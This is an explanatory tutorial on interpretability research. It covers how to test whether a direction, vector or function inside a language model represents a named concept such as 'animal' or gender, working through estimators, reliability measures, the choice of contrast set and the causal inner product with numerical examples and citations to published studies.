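# How to test whether a direction or function inside a neural network represents a named concept

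## What it means to say that a vector represents a concept

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every word that could come next. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside these models, and they look for parts of the computation that correspond to named concepts. Their usual candidate is a vector, a list of numbers that you can picture as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers have proposed vectors for gender, truthfulness, sentiment, political leaning and many other concepts.

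In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated more than 900 concept vectors in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, including one for "is an animal". In shorthand, this vector is the model's concept of animal. Satvik Golechha and Nandi Schoots doubted that the evidence supported such claims, because they ran the same procedure on nonsense categories and saw much the same geometry. Their 2024 post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists as an open question how well a given object, whether "a direction, a vector, or even a black-box function", represents a given human concept.

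### From text to probabilities

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Gemma has about 256,000 of them. The computation then passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds a list of d numbers for each token position. That list is the activation, and d is 2,048 in Gemma-2B. Write λ(x) for the activation that comes out of the last layer at the end of a text x. The model also stores one vector of length d for every token y in its vocabulary, the unembedding vector γ(y). To score y as the next token it takes the dot product of the two: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The softmax rule converts scores into probabilities:

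P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means that the model divides each exponential by the sum over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

An invented model has d = 2 and three tokens: "cat" at (2, 1), "horse" at (2, 0) and "car" at (0, 1). The text "She has always wanted a" produces the activation (0.5, 1). Its dot products with the token vectors are 2, 1 and 1, which give probabilities of about 58% for "cat" and 21% each for "horse" and "car". Adding (1, 0) to the activation changes the dot products to 4, 3 and 1. The combined probability of the two animals rises from 79% to 96%, while "cat" stays 2.7 times as likely as "horse". Adding (1, 1) to the original activation would also make the animals more likely, but it would make "cat" 7.4 times as likely as "horse", so (1, 1) is a mixture of "animal" and "cat".

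Park and colleagues build their definition on this difference. A vector represents "is an animal" if adding any positive amount of it makes an animal word more probable without changing concepts that vary independently of animals, such as the language of the text, or the odds among animals, such as mammal against bird. They prove that, given a suitable choice of origin, such a vector has the same dot product with every animal token, whether "cat" or "dog", and a dot product of zero with every other token. In trained models, they expect the dot products only to fall close to these two values.

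### Directions, vectors with a length, and functions

A direction is a vector whose length is ignored, so (1, 0) and (7, 0) are the same direction. The cosine compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite). Park and colleagues turn a direction into a vector by giving it a length. For the animal vector, that length is the score the animal tokens get against the direction at length 1. In the invented model the score is 2, so the animal vector is (2, 0). Vectors need lengths so that they can be added and subtracted. For example, the bird vector minus the mammal vector represents the contrast between the two.

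To read a concept off an activation, an analyst needs a sign and a zero point as well as a line through the space, because u and −u lie on the same line and the line has no natural zero. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) therefore distinguishes the axis from the signed coordinate u·(h − h₀), where h is the activation and h₀ is a baseline that the analyst must declare. A large coordinate may mean a large amount of a property such as loudness or weight. For something like the Matterhorn, which an image or text either concerns or does not, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the coordinate as how strongly the input evokes it.

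A function is the most general of the candidates, since it can be any rule that takes the network's numbers and returns a label or a score. A simple one uses a vector v and a threshold b to answer "yes" if v·h + b > 0. A function can also be a "black box", which here means a second neural network whose workings nobody can read. The extra generality is useful when a concept has a circular layout, as the days of the week do in some language models. A function that computes the angle around the circle can tell the seven days apart in their cyclic order, which a single direction cannot do.

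### Three meanings of "linear representation"

The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that researchers had been using the term in three senses.

In the subspace sense, a vector represents a concept if it gives the direction shared by word pairs that differ only in that concept. The vector from "king" to "queen" points the same way as the vector from "man" to "woman", and that direction represents gender. Park, Choe and Veitch examined 27 such concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and found a shared direction for all of them except the relation between a thing and its parts.

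In the measurement sense, representing a concept means that a linear probe can detect the concept in the activation. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples, and a linear probe only compares a weighted sum of the activation's values with a threshold.

For a vector to represent a concept in the intervention sense, adding it to an activation must change that concept without changing others. For example, adding a gender vector should raise the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the probability of "King" relative to "king".

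At the last layer the softmax rule ties the subspace sense to the measurement sense. Divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", take the logarithm, and the sum over all tokens cancels:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between the two word vectors therefore gives the weights for calculating which word the model makes more likely. If the differences for all gender pairs are parallel, the same direction works for every pair.

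In practice, these senses can still pick out different directions. Suppose that French text in some collection is mostly about men. A probe trained on that collection to detect French can also pick up signs of maleness, because they help predict the language. Park, Choe and Veitch point out that a direction computed from word pairs would not include those signs. Word pairs can be ambiguous, though. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2024) observe in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that, besides gender, "king" and "queen" illustrate the change from k-words to q-words and from one playing card to the next one down. Adding "man" and "woman" to the list rules out both of these other readings, but the analyst still has to name the concept that the pairs share.

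Park, Choe and Veitch proved that the three senses agree if one measures angles with what they call the causal inner product. The proof depends on the softmax rule, so it holds only at the last layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) object to using the proof as general support for the hypothesis, because most experiments with probes and interventions get their clearest results at middle layers.

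### A claim that evidence can refute

By December 2025, about 612 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis", 447 of them from that year. Lee and colleagues counted them and asked whether the phrase names a hypothesis. The strong version, that all features in a network are linear, is a hypothesis, and the circular representation of weekdays counts against it. Most papers rely on the weak version, that *some* features are linear, which no experiment can refute. When a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that it was not one of the "some" and try another feature or a newer model. Even when the weak version is true, it is of little use, because finding that gender is represented linearly doesn't show that honesty is.

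Lee and colleagues propose a replacement. Whoever makes the claim must fix four things in advance: the model M, the location l inside it, the feature f and the data distribution D. Fixing the feature means giving its correct labels y(x), a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, and a tolerance ε for the average loss. The feature is then linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b exist for which

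E over x in D of ℓ(W·emb(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε

where emb(x) is the activation at l and E is the average. If the loss counts errors, ε = 0.05 demands 95% accuracy.

Each of the four can determine whether the claim passes. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for "black stone or white stone" reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone", where "my" means the player about to move, reached 99%. At ε = 0.05, the first description of the board fails and the second passes, even though the network is the same. The data matter as much. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of one collection of analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" and under 30% of a larger collection.

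The formula does not include the error rate of a rule that ignores the activation, which users need in order to interpret the tolerance ε. For example, if 3% of the words in D name animals, a rule that always answers "not an animal" has an error rate of 0.03 and passes at ε = 0.05 with W set to zero.

Lee and colleagues also require the claimant to choose between two kinds of claim. A claim about formation concerns the path from the input to the activation, and is tested by whether the feature can be decoded from the activation. Everything in the formula above concerns formation. A claim about use concerns the path from the activation to the output. To support it, one specifies an intervention on the activation, such as adding the animal vector, and checks that the output changes as it would if the input had differed in that concept. A probe with 99% accuracy can support a claim about formation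 without supporting one about use. A feature's formation may even be explained without reference to its use. For example, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the layout of the animal hierarchy from how often words appear near each other.

Philosophers and neuroscientists have drawn similar distinctions. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the format makes it usable, and the system does use it. For example, the signal leaving the retina carries the identity of the object in view, but no linear decoder can extract it until the brain has processed the signal further. If carrying information were enough for representation, a person's heart rate would represent their excitement. *Artificial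 Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) uses a stricter standard, under which a part of the model must activate with instances of the concept, and removing or altering that part must change the concept's role in the prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether a representation must also be capable of error. Harding (2023) included this among three criteria for language models, along with information and use, while *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it as unnecessary for deciding whether something is a representation. The question matters in practice because, if the animal vector gives a high score to "teddy bear", either the model has misclassified teddy bears or the analyst has misnamed a vector for furry things with faces. A correlation between scores and labels cannot show which explanation is correct.

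### What people contribute

The correct labels y(x) come from people. Park and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and counted a word as an animal word if it appeared anywhere below "animal". This method puts each word either in the category or outside it, but membership in human categories can be a matter of degree, and people differ about it in more than one way.

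Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, asked 250 psychology students to sort 24 items for each of eight categories, including fish, insects and sports. Two students may both judge sports by physical effort, for example, but disagree on how much effort an activity such as hiking must involve to qualify. Verheyen and Storms call this vagueness. They call it ambiguity when students use different criteria. For instance, one student may judge by effort and consider hiking a better example of a sport than darts, while another judges by rules and competition and prefers darts. Their analysis found ambiguity as well as vagueness, contrary to the usual assumption. For a concept vector, a different cut-off changes only the threshold b, while a different criterion calls for a different direction.

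People differ in what they mean by even ordinary animal words. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half the participants compared politicians instead of animals. When asked the same question again, people gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. The team estimated that a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of its meaning. People surely agree much more often on whether a dog is an animal than on such comparisons, but any disagreement limits how well a vector can score. If two labellers disagree on 10% of the items, any yes-or-no rule contradicts one of them on each of those items, so its error rates against the two labellers add up to at least 10%.

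Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) conclude in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation is interpretable only to a particular person. A label from a public dataset may have a familiar name but a meaning that the user of the explanation does not share. They add that a good match with the labels can hide leakage, in which the representation of one concept contains information about another.

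### Faithfulness and identifiability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a vector or function matches what the model encodes and uses, not only what an analyst can read out. A vector or function is identifiable under a test if the evidence the test allows is compatible with only one answer, up to stated changes such as rescaling. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the term to vectors added to activations to change a model's output. Such a vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, has the same effect on the output for every prompt and at every strength.

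Suppose a network's activation at some layer has two entries. The first is +1 for sentences about animals and −1 for other sentences, and the later layers read only this entry. The second is the length of the sentence in tens of words, and the later layers ignore it. The vector (1, 0) is faithful to the animal concept. It passes a test that adds the vector to the activation and observes the output, but so do (1, 5) and (1, −3), because the second entry has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath make the same argument for real models. If a vector v works, one can add a vector v₀ that the later layers ignore, and v + v₀ will, to a first approximation, work just as well.

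Instead of a test, we can use a recipe that averages the activations of the animal sentences and subtracts the average of the rest. The recipe gives exactly one answer for a given set of sentences. If the animal sentences average 30 words and the others 10, it gives (1, 3) − (−1, 1) = (2, 2). The data identify this vector completely, but it is not faithful, because it points as much towards long sentences as towards animals. A unique answer does not even require a real concept. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* defines a "blegg" as any of the letters a, b and c, in a toy model whose six token vectors are at right angles to each other. The sum of the three vectors for those letters picks out bleggs perfectly, whether or not the model uses the category.

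## Estimating a concept vector from labelled examples

In the last example, subtracting one average from another gave the vector (2, 2) for the animal sentences, although half of it reflected sentence length. Other methods can give different vectors for the same sentences, so two vectors proposed for one concept may differ because of the method or because each comes from a limited sample.

### Six estimators

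The simplest recipe takes n examples of the concept and averages their vectors h₁ to hₙ. These can be activations for texts about animals or unembedding vectors for animal words. The result is the class mean:

m = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n

A class mean contains everything its examples share, including what they share with all other text. If the animal examples have the mean (3.5, 3) and the rest have the mean (2.5, 3), the cosine between the two means is 0.99, so the animal mean is not much use as an animal vector. For this reason, *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average over the model's whole vocabulary, which it treats as an offset without meaning.

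An analyst who also has examples without the concept can take the difference of class means, m₊ − m₋. In the case above, this difference is (1, 0), because the shared part cancels.

Averaging over counterfactual pairs means subtracting "king" from "queen", "man" from "woman" and so on, then averaging the differences. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so on the same words this method gives the same vector as the previous one. Valois and colleagues therefore write the direction from male to female as the "female" vector minus the "male" vector. Pairing helps through the choice of words. "King" and "queen" are both royal, so royalty largely cancels within the pair, whereas in two unmatched lists it cancels only if both contain equally many royals.

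Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts the difference of means for the way examples vary within a class:

w = Σ⁻¹(m₊ − m₋)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among examples with the same label and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which examples with the same label vary a lot.

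Logistic regression searches for the weights w and offset b that make the labels most probable. With t = 1 for animal examples and t = −1 for the others, it minimises the sum over all examples of

log(1 + exp(−t(w·h + b)))

and usually adds a penalty on long weight vectors. The analyst then uses w as the concept vector. When the space has more dimensions than there are examples, infinitely many weight vectors can usually separate the two classes without error, and the penalty determines which of them comes out.

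The first principal component is the unit vector u for which the scores u·h have the largest variance. It needs no labels, and its sign is arbitrary. It matches a named concept only if that concept is the largest source of variation in the examples. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* found that, for words from a branch of WordNet, successive components separate the sub-branches from coarse to fine. An analyst looking for a fine distinction in the first component will therefore probably find a broader one.

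### Reading directions and writing directions

Suppose that half the sentences in a collection are about animals and that activations have two entries. The animal sentences have the mean (0.5, 0) and the others (−0.5, 0), so the means differ by (1, 0). Within each class both entries have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. LDA then gives

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) · [[1, −0.8], [−0.8, 1]]

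Σ⁻¹(1, 0) = (2.78, −2.22)

This vector is proportional to (1, −0.8). Its cosine with the mean difference is 1/√(1 + 0.64) = 0.78, an angle of 39 degrees.

The second entry has the same average in both classes, so it can't detect animals on its own, but it helps estimate the noise in the first entry. When the second entry is high, the first is probably high too, for reasons unrelated to animals, and subtracting 0.8 times the second entry removes this shared noise. The average scores of the two classes stay 1 apart, while the variance within each class falls from 1 to 0.36. If both classes are normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means classifies 69% of sentences correctly along (1, 0) and 80% along (1, −0.8).

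| Estimator | Direction, at length 1 | Cosine with the mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | (1, 0) | 1 | 69% |
| LDA, or logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty | (0.78, −0.62) | 0.78 | 80% |
| First principal component | (0.76, 0.65) | 0.76 | 61% |

The discriminant and the first principal component are about equally close to the mean difference, yet the cosine between them is only 0.19.

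The brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a more extreme example. One measurement equals the target minus some noise, and a second measurement is the noise itself. Their sum equals the target, so both get a weight of 1, even though the second is unrelated to the target.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, assign two directions to each concept. They write an activation as x = αs + βd, where α is the amount of the concept present, s is the writing direction, along which the concept moves the activation, and βd is everything unrelated to the concept. The reading direction w must satisfy w·s = 1 and w·d = 0, so that w·x = α. It need not be parallel to s. In an image model, the reading direction shows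 where in a picture the concept appears, and moving the activation along the writing direction tests how the prediction responds to the concept.

An analyst who has only the reading direction can recover the other one. If z = w·x is the score, then

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

In the two-entry example, the covariance over all sentences, with both classes pooled, is [[1.25, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Multiplying it by w = (1, −0.8) gives cov(x, z) = (0.61, 0). Dividing by the variance of z, which is 0.61, gives s = (1, 0), which again equals the difference of means. The formula comes from brain imaging, where the tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) warns that poor classifier weights produce poor patterns. If w barely classifies above chance, the recovered s is not very reliable.

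In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared the difference of means with the weights of a linear classifier in trained image classifiers. They inserted a timestamp into some skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays, and generated cartoon birds whose parts they could swap. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept changed the activation. At all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three data sets, the difference of means had a higher cosine with this change than the classifier weights did. The classifier weights were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison favoured the difference of means, since the "true" direction was itself a difference between activations, but it does confirm that in real networks a direction can separate the images better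 and still align less well with the change the concept causes.

A classifier's weights also depend on the units of each coordinate. Pahde and colleagues multiplied the coordinate that carries the concept by 1,000 in a toy data set. The mean difference still pointed along that coordinate, but the classifier's weight on it shrank in proportion. In the example above, rescaling the first entry the same way would change the classifier's weights from (1, −0.8) to (0.001, −0.8), which points almost entirely along the entry unrelated to animals. Scaling every coordinate to the same variance before fitting avoids this, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

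The classifier's direction is often the better choice for reading a concept from activations. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) used attribute directions to infer which WordNet categories include which others. Directions fitted to separate the classes outperformed class means in every domain tested, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of up to 77.1 out of 100.

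### The WordNet vectors of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues estimated their vectors from unembedding vectors, without running any text through the model. They kept WordNet categories with at least 50 words, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They used only tokens that begin with a space, because the model uses these to start a new word. Where a category had a single subcategory, they merged the two. They ran the analysis on Gemma-2B and repeated it for the nouns on LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

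Words that a model splits into several tokens have no unembedding vector of their own, so the method cannot use them. Valois and colleagues found that, for most models, single tokens cover less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet. The animal vector is therefore estimated only from animal words common enough to be single tokens.

Let g be the vector of a random token from the category, after centring and whitening (a change of coordinates that determines how one measures angles). The estimate has a direction u and a length:

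u = Cov(g)⁺E(g) / ‖Cov(g)⁺E(g)‖

ℓ = (u·E(g)) u

E(g) is the class mean, Cov(g) is the covariance within the class, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. The formula is LDA with a single class. It has no separate set of negative examples, so it compares the class with the centre of the vocabulary.

LDA fits the requirement that an animal vector have the same dot product with every animal token, because the direction Cov(g)⁻¹E(g) minimizes the variation in those dot products relative to their average. Park and colleagues also tried the plain class mean and found that the dot products for the category's words varied more.

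A direction ℓ for reading *token vectors* is also suitable for adding to activations, because adding it raises each token's score by ℓ·g, where g is the token's vector. If ℓ·g is the same for every animal token, adding ℓ raises their scores equally and doesn't favour "cat" over "horse".

Estimating the covariance is the hard part. Fifty words vary along at most 49 independent directions in Gemma's 2,048-dimensional space, so a covariance matrix computed from them has no inverse. Park and colleagues used the Ledoit–Wolf method, which mixes the computed matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix. Giving the identity more weight brings the resulting vector closer to the class mean. In the two-entry example, an equal mixture changes the vector from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.4) and raises its cosine with the mean difference from 0.78 to 0.93. The published vectors for small categories are therefore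 probably a compromise between LDA and the class mean.

### How far chance moves a vector

Even with a fixed recipe, a different sample of words gives a different vector. The size of the effect is easiest to derive for the class mean. Suppose each example equals a true mean μ plus noise, independent across examples and coordinates, with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. The average m of n examples then equals μ plus an error e. Each coordinate of e has variance σ²/n, so the squared length of e is about dσ²/n. In a high-dimensional space e is also nearly at right angles to μ, which gives

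m·μ ≈ ‖μ‖²

‖m‖² ≈ ‖μ‖² + dσ²/n

Dividing the first by the lengths of m and μ gives the expected cosine between the estimate and the true mean:

cos(m, μ) ≈ 1/√(1 + k), where k = dσ²/(n‖μ‖²)

Now take a second estimate m′ from n new examples. Its error is independent of the first, so m·m′ is still about ‖μ‖², but both lengths are now too large:

cos(m, m′) ≈ 1/(1 + k)

Suppose d = 2,048, σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 10. With fifty examples, the error in any single coordinate of the estimated mean is small, but the errors in all 2,048 coordinates add up to a vector of length 6.4, so k = (6.4/10)² = 0.41. The estimate then has a cosine of about 0.84 with the true mean, and two independent estimates have a cosine of about 0.71 with each other. With ten examples, these cosines drop to 0.57 and 0.33. Two estimates would need about 390 examples each to reach a cosine of 0.95 with each other.

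A difference of means is noisier still, because both averages contribute error. With n examples in each class, k doubles, and the distance between the class means replaces ‖μ‖. If the means are 5 apart, two independent estimates from fifty examples per class have an expected cosine of only 0.23. In real activations, noise is correlated and unequal across coordinates, so the sum of the variances of all coordinates replaces dσ², and the formulas become less accurate.

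A low cosine between two concept vectors may be due to noise from estimating them with few examples. If someone computes one "honesty" vector from ten examples and another from ten different examples, a cosine of 0.33 between them is not yet evidence that they represent different things.

### Split-half reliability

In practice nobody knows σ or ‖μ‖, but the data can show how reproducible a vector is. Split the examples at random into two halves, estimate a vector from each, take the cosine r, and average over many splits. Each half has only n/2 examples, so r understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, makes the adjustment:

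g(r) = 2r/(1 + r)

For the class mean, this follows from the formulas above. Halving n doubles k, so r = 1/(1 + 2k) and g(r) = 1/(1 + k). In the earlier case with fifty examples, the estimates from the two halves have an expected cosine of 0.55, and g(0.55) = 0.71.

Noise also lowers the cosine between vectors for two different concepts A and B. If the errors are independent, the observed cosine is about the true cosine times √(g(r_A)·g(r_B)). Dividing by that factor corrects for the loss, which psychologists call the correction for attenuation. For example, if both vectors have a reliability g(r) of 0.71 and their observed cosine is 0.5, the corrected cosine is 0.5/0.71 = 0.70. Two noisy copies of the same vector with this reliability would have an expected cosine of 0.71.

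In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) applied split-half tests to sentiment. For each language, they used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message in each pair. They kept all pairs on a topic in the same half, because a topic shared between halves would make them look more alike than independent samples. They used ten topics to choose a layer and the other fifteen to measure agreement. Across four models, agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 in English, from 0.59 to 0.76 in Hausa and from 0.10 to 0.40 in Yoruba.

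The lowest value came from Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its Yoruba vector a reliability of 0.18. The vector's expected cosine with the one that unlimited data would give is the square root of the reliability, about 0.43. A logistic-regression probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, where guessing gives 50%. A probe can therefore detect a concept in the activations better than chance even when the vector extracted for that concept is mostly noise.

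Probe weights were less reproducible than mean differences in all 23 comparisons. In English on the same small model, agreement between the two halves was 0.86 for mean differences and 0.52 for probe weights. Said and colleagues picked the layers where mean differences agreed best, which favours mean differences, but the gap is so large that layer choice is unlikely to explain all of it.

A vector can be reproducible and still represent the wrong concept. For one model in Yoruba, with activations averaged over all tokens, the highest agreement at any layer was 0.94. At that layer, the "sentiment" vector had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.997 with a vector that separated long messages from short ones. Said and colleagues therefore excluded layers where this similarity was 0.15 or more.

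### The choice of contrast set

A difference of means depends as much on the negative examples (the contrast set) as on the positive ones. Suppose the first entry of a vector is 1 for living things and the second is 1 for things that move. Animals are at (1, 1), plants at (1, 0) and cars at (0, 1). Animals minus plants gives (0, 1), a vector for movement, and animals minus cars gives (1, 0), a vector for life. The cosine between these vectors is zero, even though both use the same animal examples and an analyst could label either one "animal". A contrast set with equal numbers of plants and cars gives (0.5, 0.5). More data would not make these vectors converge, because each estimates a different difference in means.

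The origin of the texts can similarly affect the vector. Said and colleagues compared vectors from Hausa and Yoruba messages by native writers with vectors from translations of the English messages, keeping the concept, language, topics and layer the same. Across fifteen combinations of model, language and way of reading the activations, the median cosine similarity to the vector from native writers' messages was 0.34 for human translations and 0.40 for machine translations.

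Some of that distance is noise, which the correction for attenuation helps to estimate. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B, the native and machine-translated vectors had a cosine of 0.58, below the 0.82 expected from their reliabilities alone. The 95% interval for this shortfall runs from 0.04 to 0.45, so the two sets of texts probably produce different vectors. The shortfall was clearly above zero in seven of the fifteen comparisons with machine translation but in none with human translation, even though the human translations had the lower median cosine. Vectors from the human translations were usually the least reproducible, so noise could account for their distance from the native ones.

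The correction fails when the errors are not independent. Said and colleagues also translated the native messages into English and back. In all fifteen cases, the resulting vectors were closer to the native ones than the reliabilities predicted. The back-translated messages came from the same sentences as the originals, so both vectors shared the same sampling errors.

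## What cosines between concept vectors show

The comparison of native and translated messages used the ordinary cosine to test whether two vectors for one concept point in similar directions. Researchers also use cosines to support claims about different concepts, such as that the vector for gender is perpendicular to the one for language, or that the vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector. Whether such a claim is true depends on how one measures angles, and a language model's outputs do not determine which way of measuring them is correct.

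### Changing the angles without changing the outputs

The invented model from the first section has the tokens "cat" at (2, 1), "horse" at (2, 0) and "car" at (0, 1). The activation (0.5, 1) gives them scores of 2, 1 and 1. Now replace every token vector γ by Aγ + β and every activation λ by A⁻ᵀλ. Here A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and β is any fixed vector. The new score of a token is

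(A⁻ᵀλ)·(Aγ + β) = λ·γ + (A⁻ᵀλ)·β

The last term is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves every probability unchanged for any text.

With A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and β = 0, "cat" moves to (3, 1), "horse" stays at (2, 0), "car" moves to (1, 1), and the activation becomes (0.5, 0.5). The scores are still 2, 1 and 1, but the cosine between "horse" and "car" rises from 0 to 0.71. "Horse" still points along (1, 0), while "car" now points along (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). If β is (10, 10) with the same A, every score rises by 10 and the cosine rises to 0.996, again with no change in the probabilities.

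Park, Choe and Veitch point out that the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for all of these sets of coordinates. By choosing A, we can give any two non-parallel vectors any cosine between −1 and 1, or put up to d linearly independent concept vectors exactly at right angles to each other.

The change preserves some relations. Parallel vectors stay parallel, so the vector from "king" to "queen" still points the same way as the one from "man" to "woman" if it did before. The dot product of an activation with the difference between two token vectors also stays the same, because it determines the odds between the two tokens. β cancels whenever one token vector is subtracted from another, so the choice of origin affects an animal vector estimated from a class mean but not a gender vector estimated from word pairs.

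### The causal inner product

A general way of measuring angles uses a symmetric matrix M:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀMv

cos(u, v) = ⟨u, v⟩ / √(⟨u, u⟩⟨v, v⟩)

M must be positive definite, meaning every nonzero vector has a positive length. The ordinary cosine sets M to the identity matrix.

Park, Choe and Veitch choose the matrix M so that the inner product it defines puts the vectors of any two causally separable concepts at right angles. They call such an inner product causal. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the contrast between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because no word can be both French and Russian. Because the definition of a causal inner product requires right angles between separable concepts,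 observing them is a finding only if M comes from a source other than the concept vectors.

That source is the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch assume that the scores of a token drawn uniformly at random on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, learning that a random token is French should tell you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about the list of tokens, so it can hold even if French passages in running text are mostly about men. Given this assumption, one matrix that qualifies is the inverse of the covariance matrix of all token vectors, M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

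Suppose the vocabulary consists of "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1). The gender vector is (1, 0) and the French vector is (1, 1), with an ordinary cosine of 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

Cov(γ) = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]

Cov(γ)⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 8]]

Multiplying the French vector by the inverse gives (0, 4). The dot product of this result with the gender vector is zero, so the gender and French vectors are at right angles under the causal inner product.

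The same matrix turns a vector for comparing tokens into one for adding to activations. It turns the gender vector (1, 0) into (4, −4). Adding (4, −4) to an activation raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 4 and leaves the score of "roi" relative to "king" unchanged. Adding (1, 0) instead would also raise the score of "roi" relative to "king".

Analysts usually whiten the token vectors first, replacing each γ with Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ − γ̄), where γ̄ is the average over the vocabulary. The ordinary cosine between whitened vectors equals the causal cosine between the original ones.

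The result depends on which tokens the vocabulary contains. Removing "reine" from the example without changing the other three vectors raises the estimated cosine between gender and French from 0 to 0.5, because the only French word left is masculine and the two concepts are now correlated across tokens. Real vocabularies have gaps of this kind. LLaMA-2 has no token for "princess", which it splits into "prin" and "cess", and its token "est" is both a French word and the start of "estuary".

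Even a perfect vocabulary would not determine M. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, and requiring d separable concepts to be at right angles to each other fixes d(d − 1)/2 of them. The remaining d parameters set the relative lengths of the d concept vectors. In the four-token example, the step from "king" to "reine" is the sum of the gender vector and the French vector. If both have the same length, the cosine between this step and the gender vector is 0.71. If the gender vector is three times as long as the French vector, the cosine is 0.95. Both inner products are causal. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing among causal inner products and use Cov(γ)⁻¹ because it gives a simple formula. Their theory therefore predicts which cosines are zero, but not how large the others are.

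### The test on LLaMA-2

Park, Choe and Veitch computed causal cosines between their 27 concept vectors in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where d is 4,096. Each vector was an average over word pairs, with as few as 4 pairs for "he" to "his" and as many as 63 for singular to plural. Most cosines were close to zero. The larger ones were mainly among ten verb-form concepts and among four language pairs. Capitalisation also had clearly non-zero cosines with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park, Choe and Veitch suggest that this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals, while German capitalises all nouns.

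In LLaMA-2, the ordinary cosine was also near zero for most separable concepts, which the theory gave no reason to expect. This may be due to how training starts or proceeds. The causal cosine still did better in some cases. The contrast between common and rare words had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts, and whitening made them much smaller. In Gemma-2B, only the causal cosines showed a sensible pattern.

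Near-zero cosines are weak evidence in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where random directions are also nearly perpendicular. The blocks are more informative, but shared words probably account for part of them. The list for "verb to third person" contains the pair "accept" and "accepts", and the list for "verb to past tense" contains "accept" and "accepted". Suppose two such lists used exactly the same base verbs, and all token vectors were perpendicular and equally long. Both concept vectors would then be computed by subtracting the same average of base verbs, which alone would give them a cosine of 0.5. English-to-French also has a high causal cosine with French-to-German and a low one with German-to-Spanish. Park, Choe and Veitch attribute this to the first two concepts both involving French, but their lists may also share French tokens, which would explain it too.

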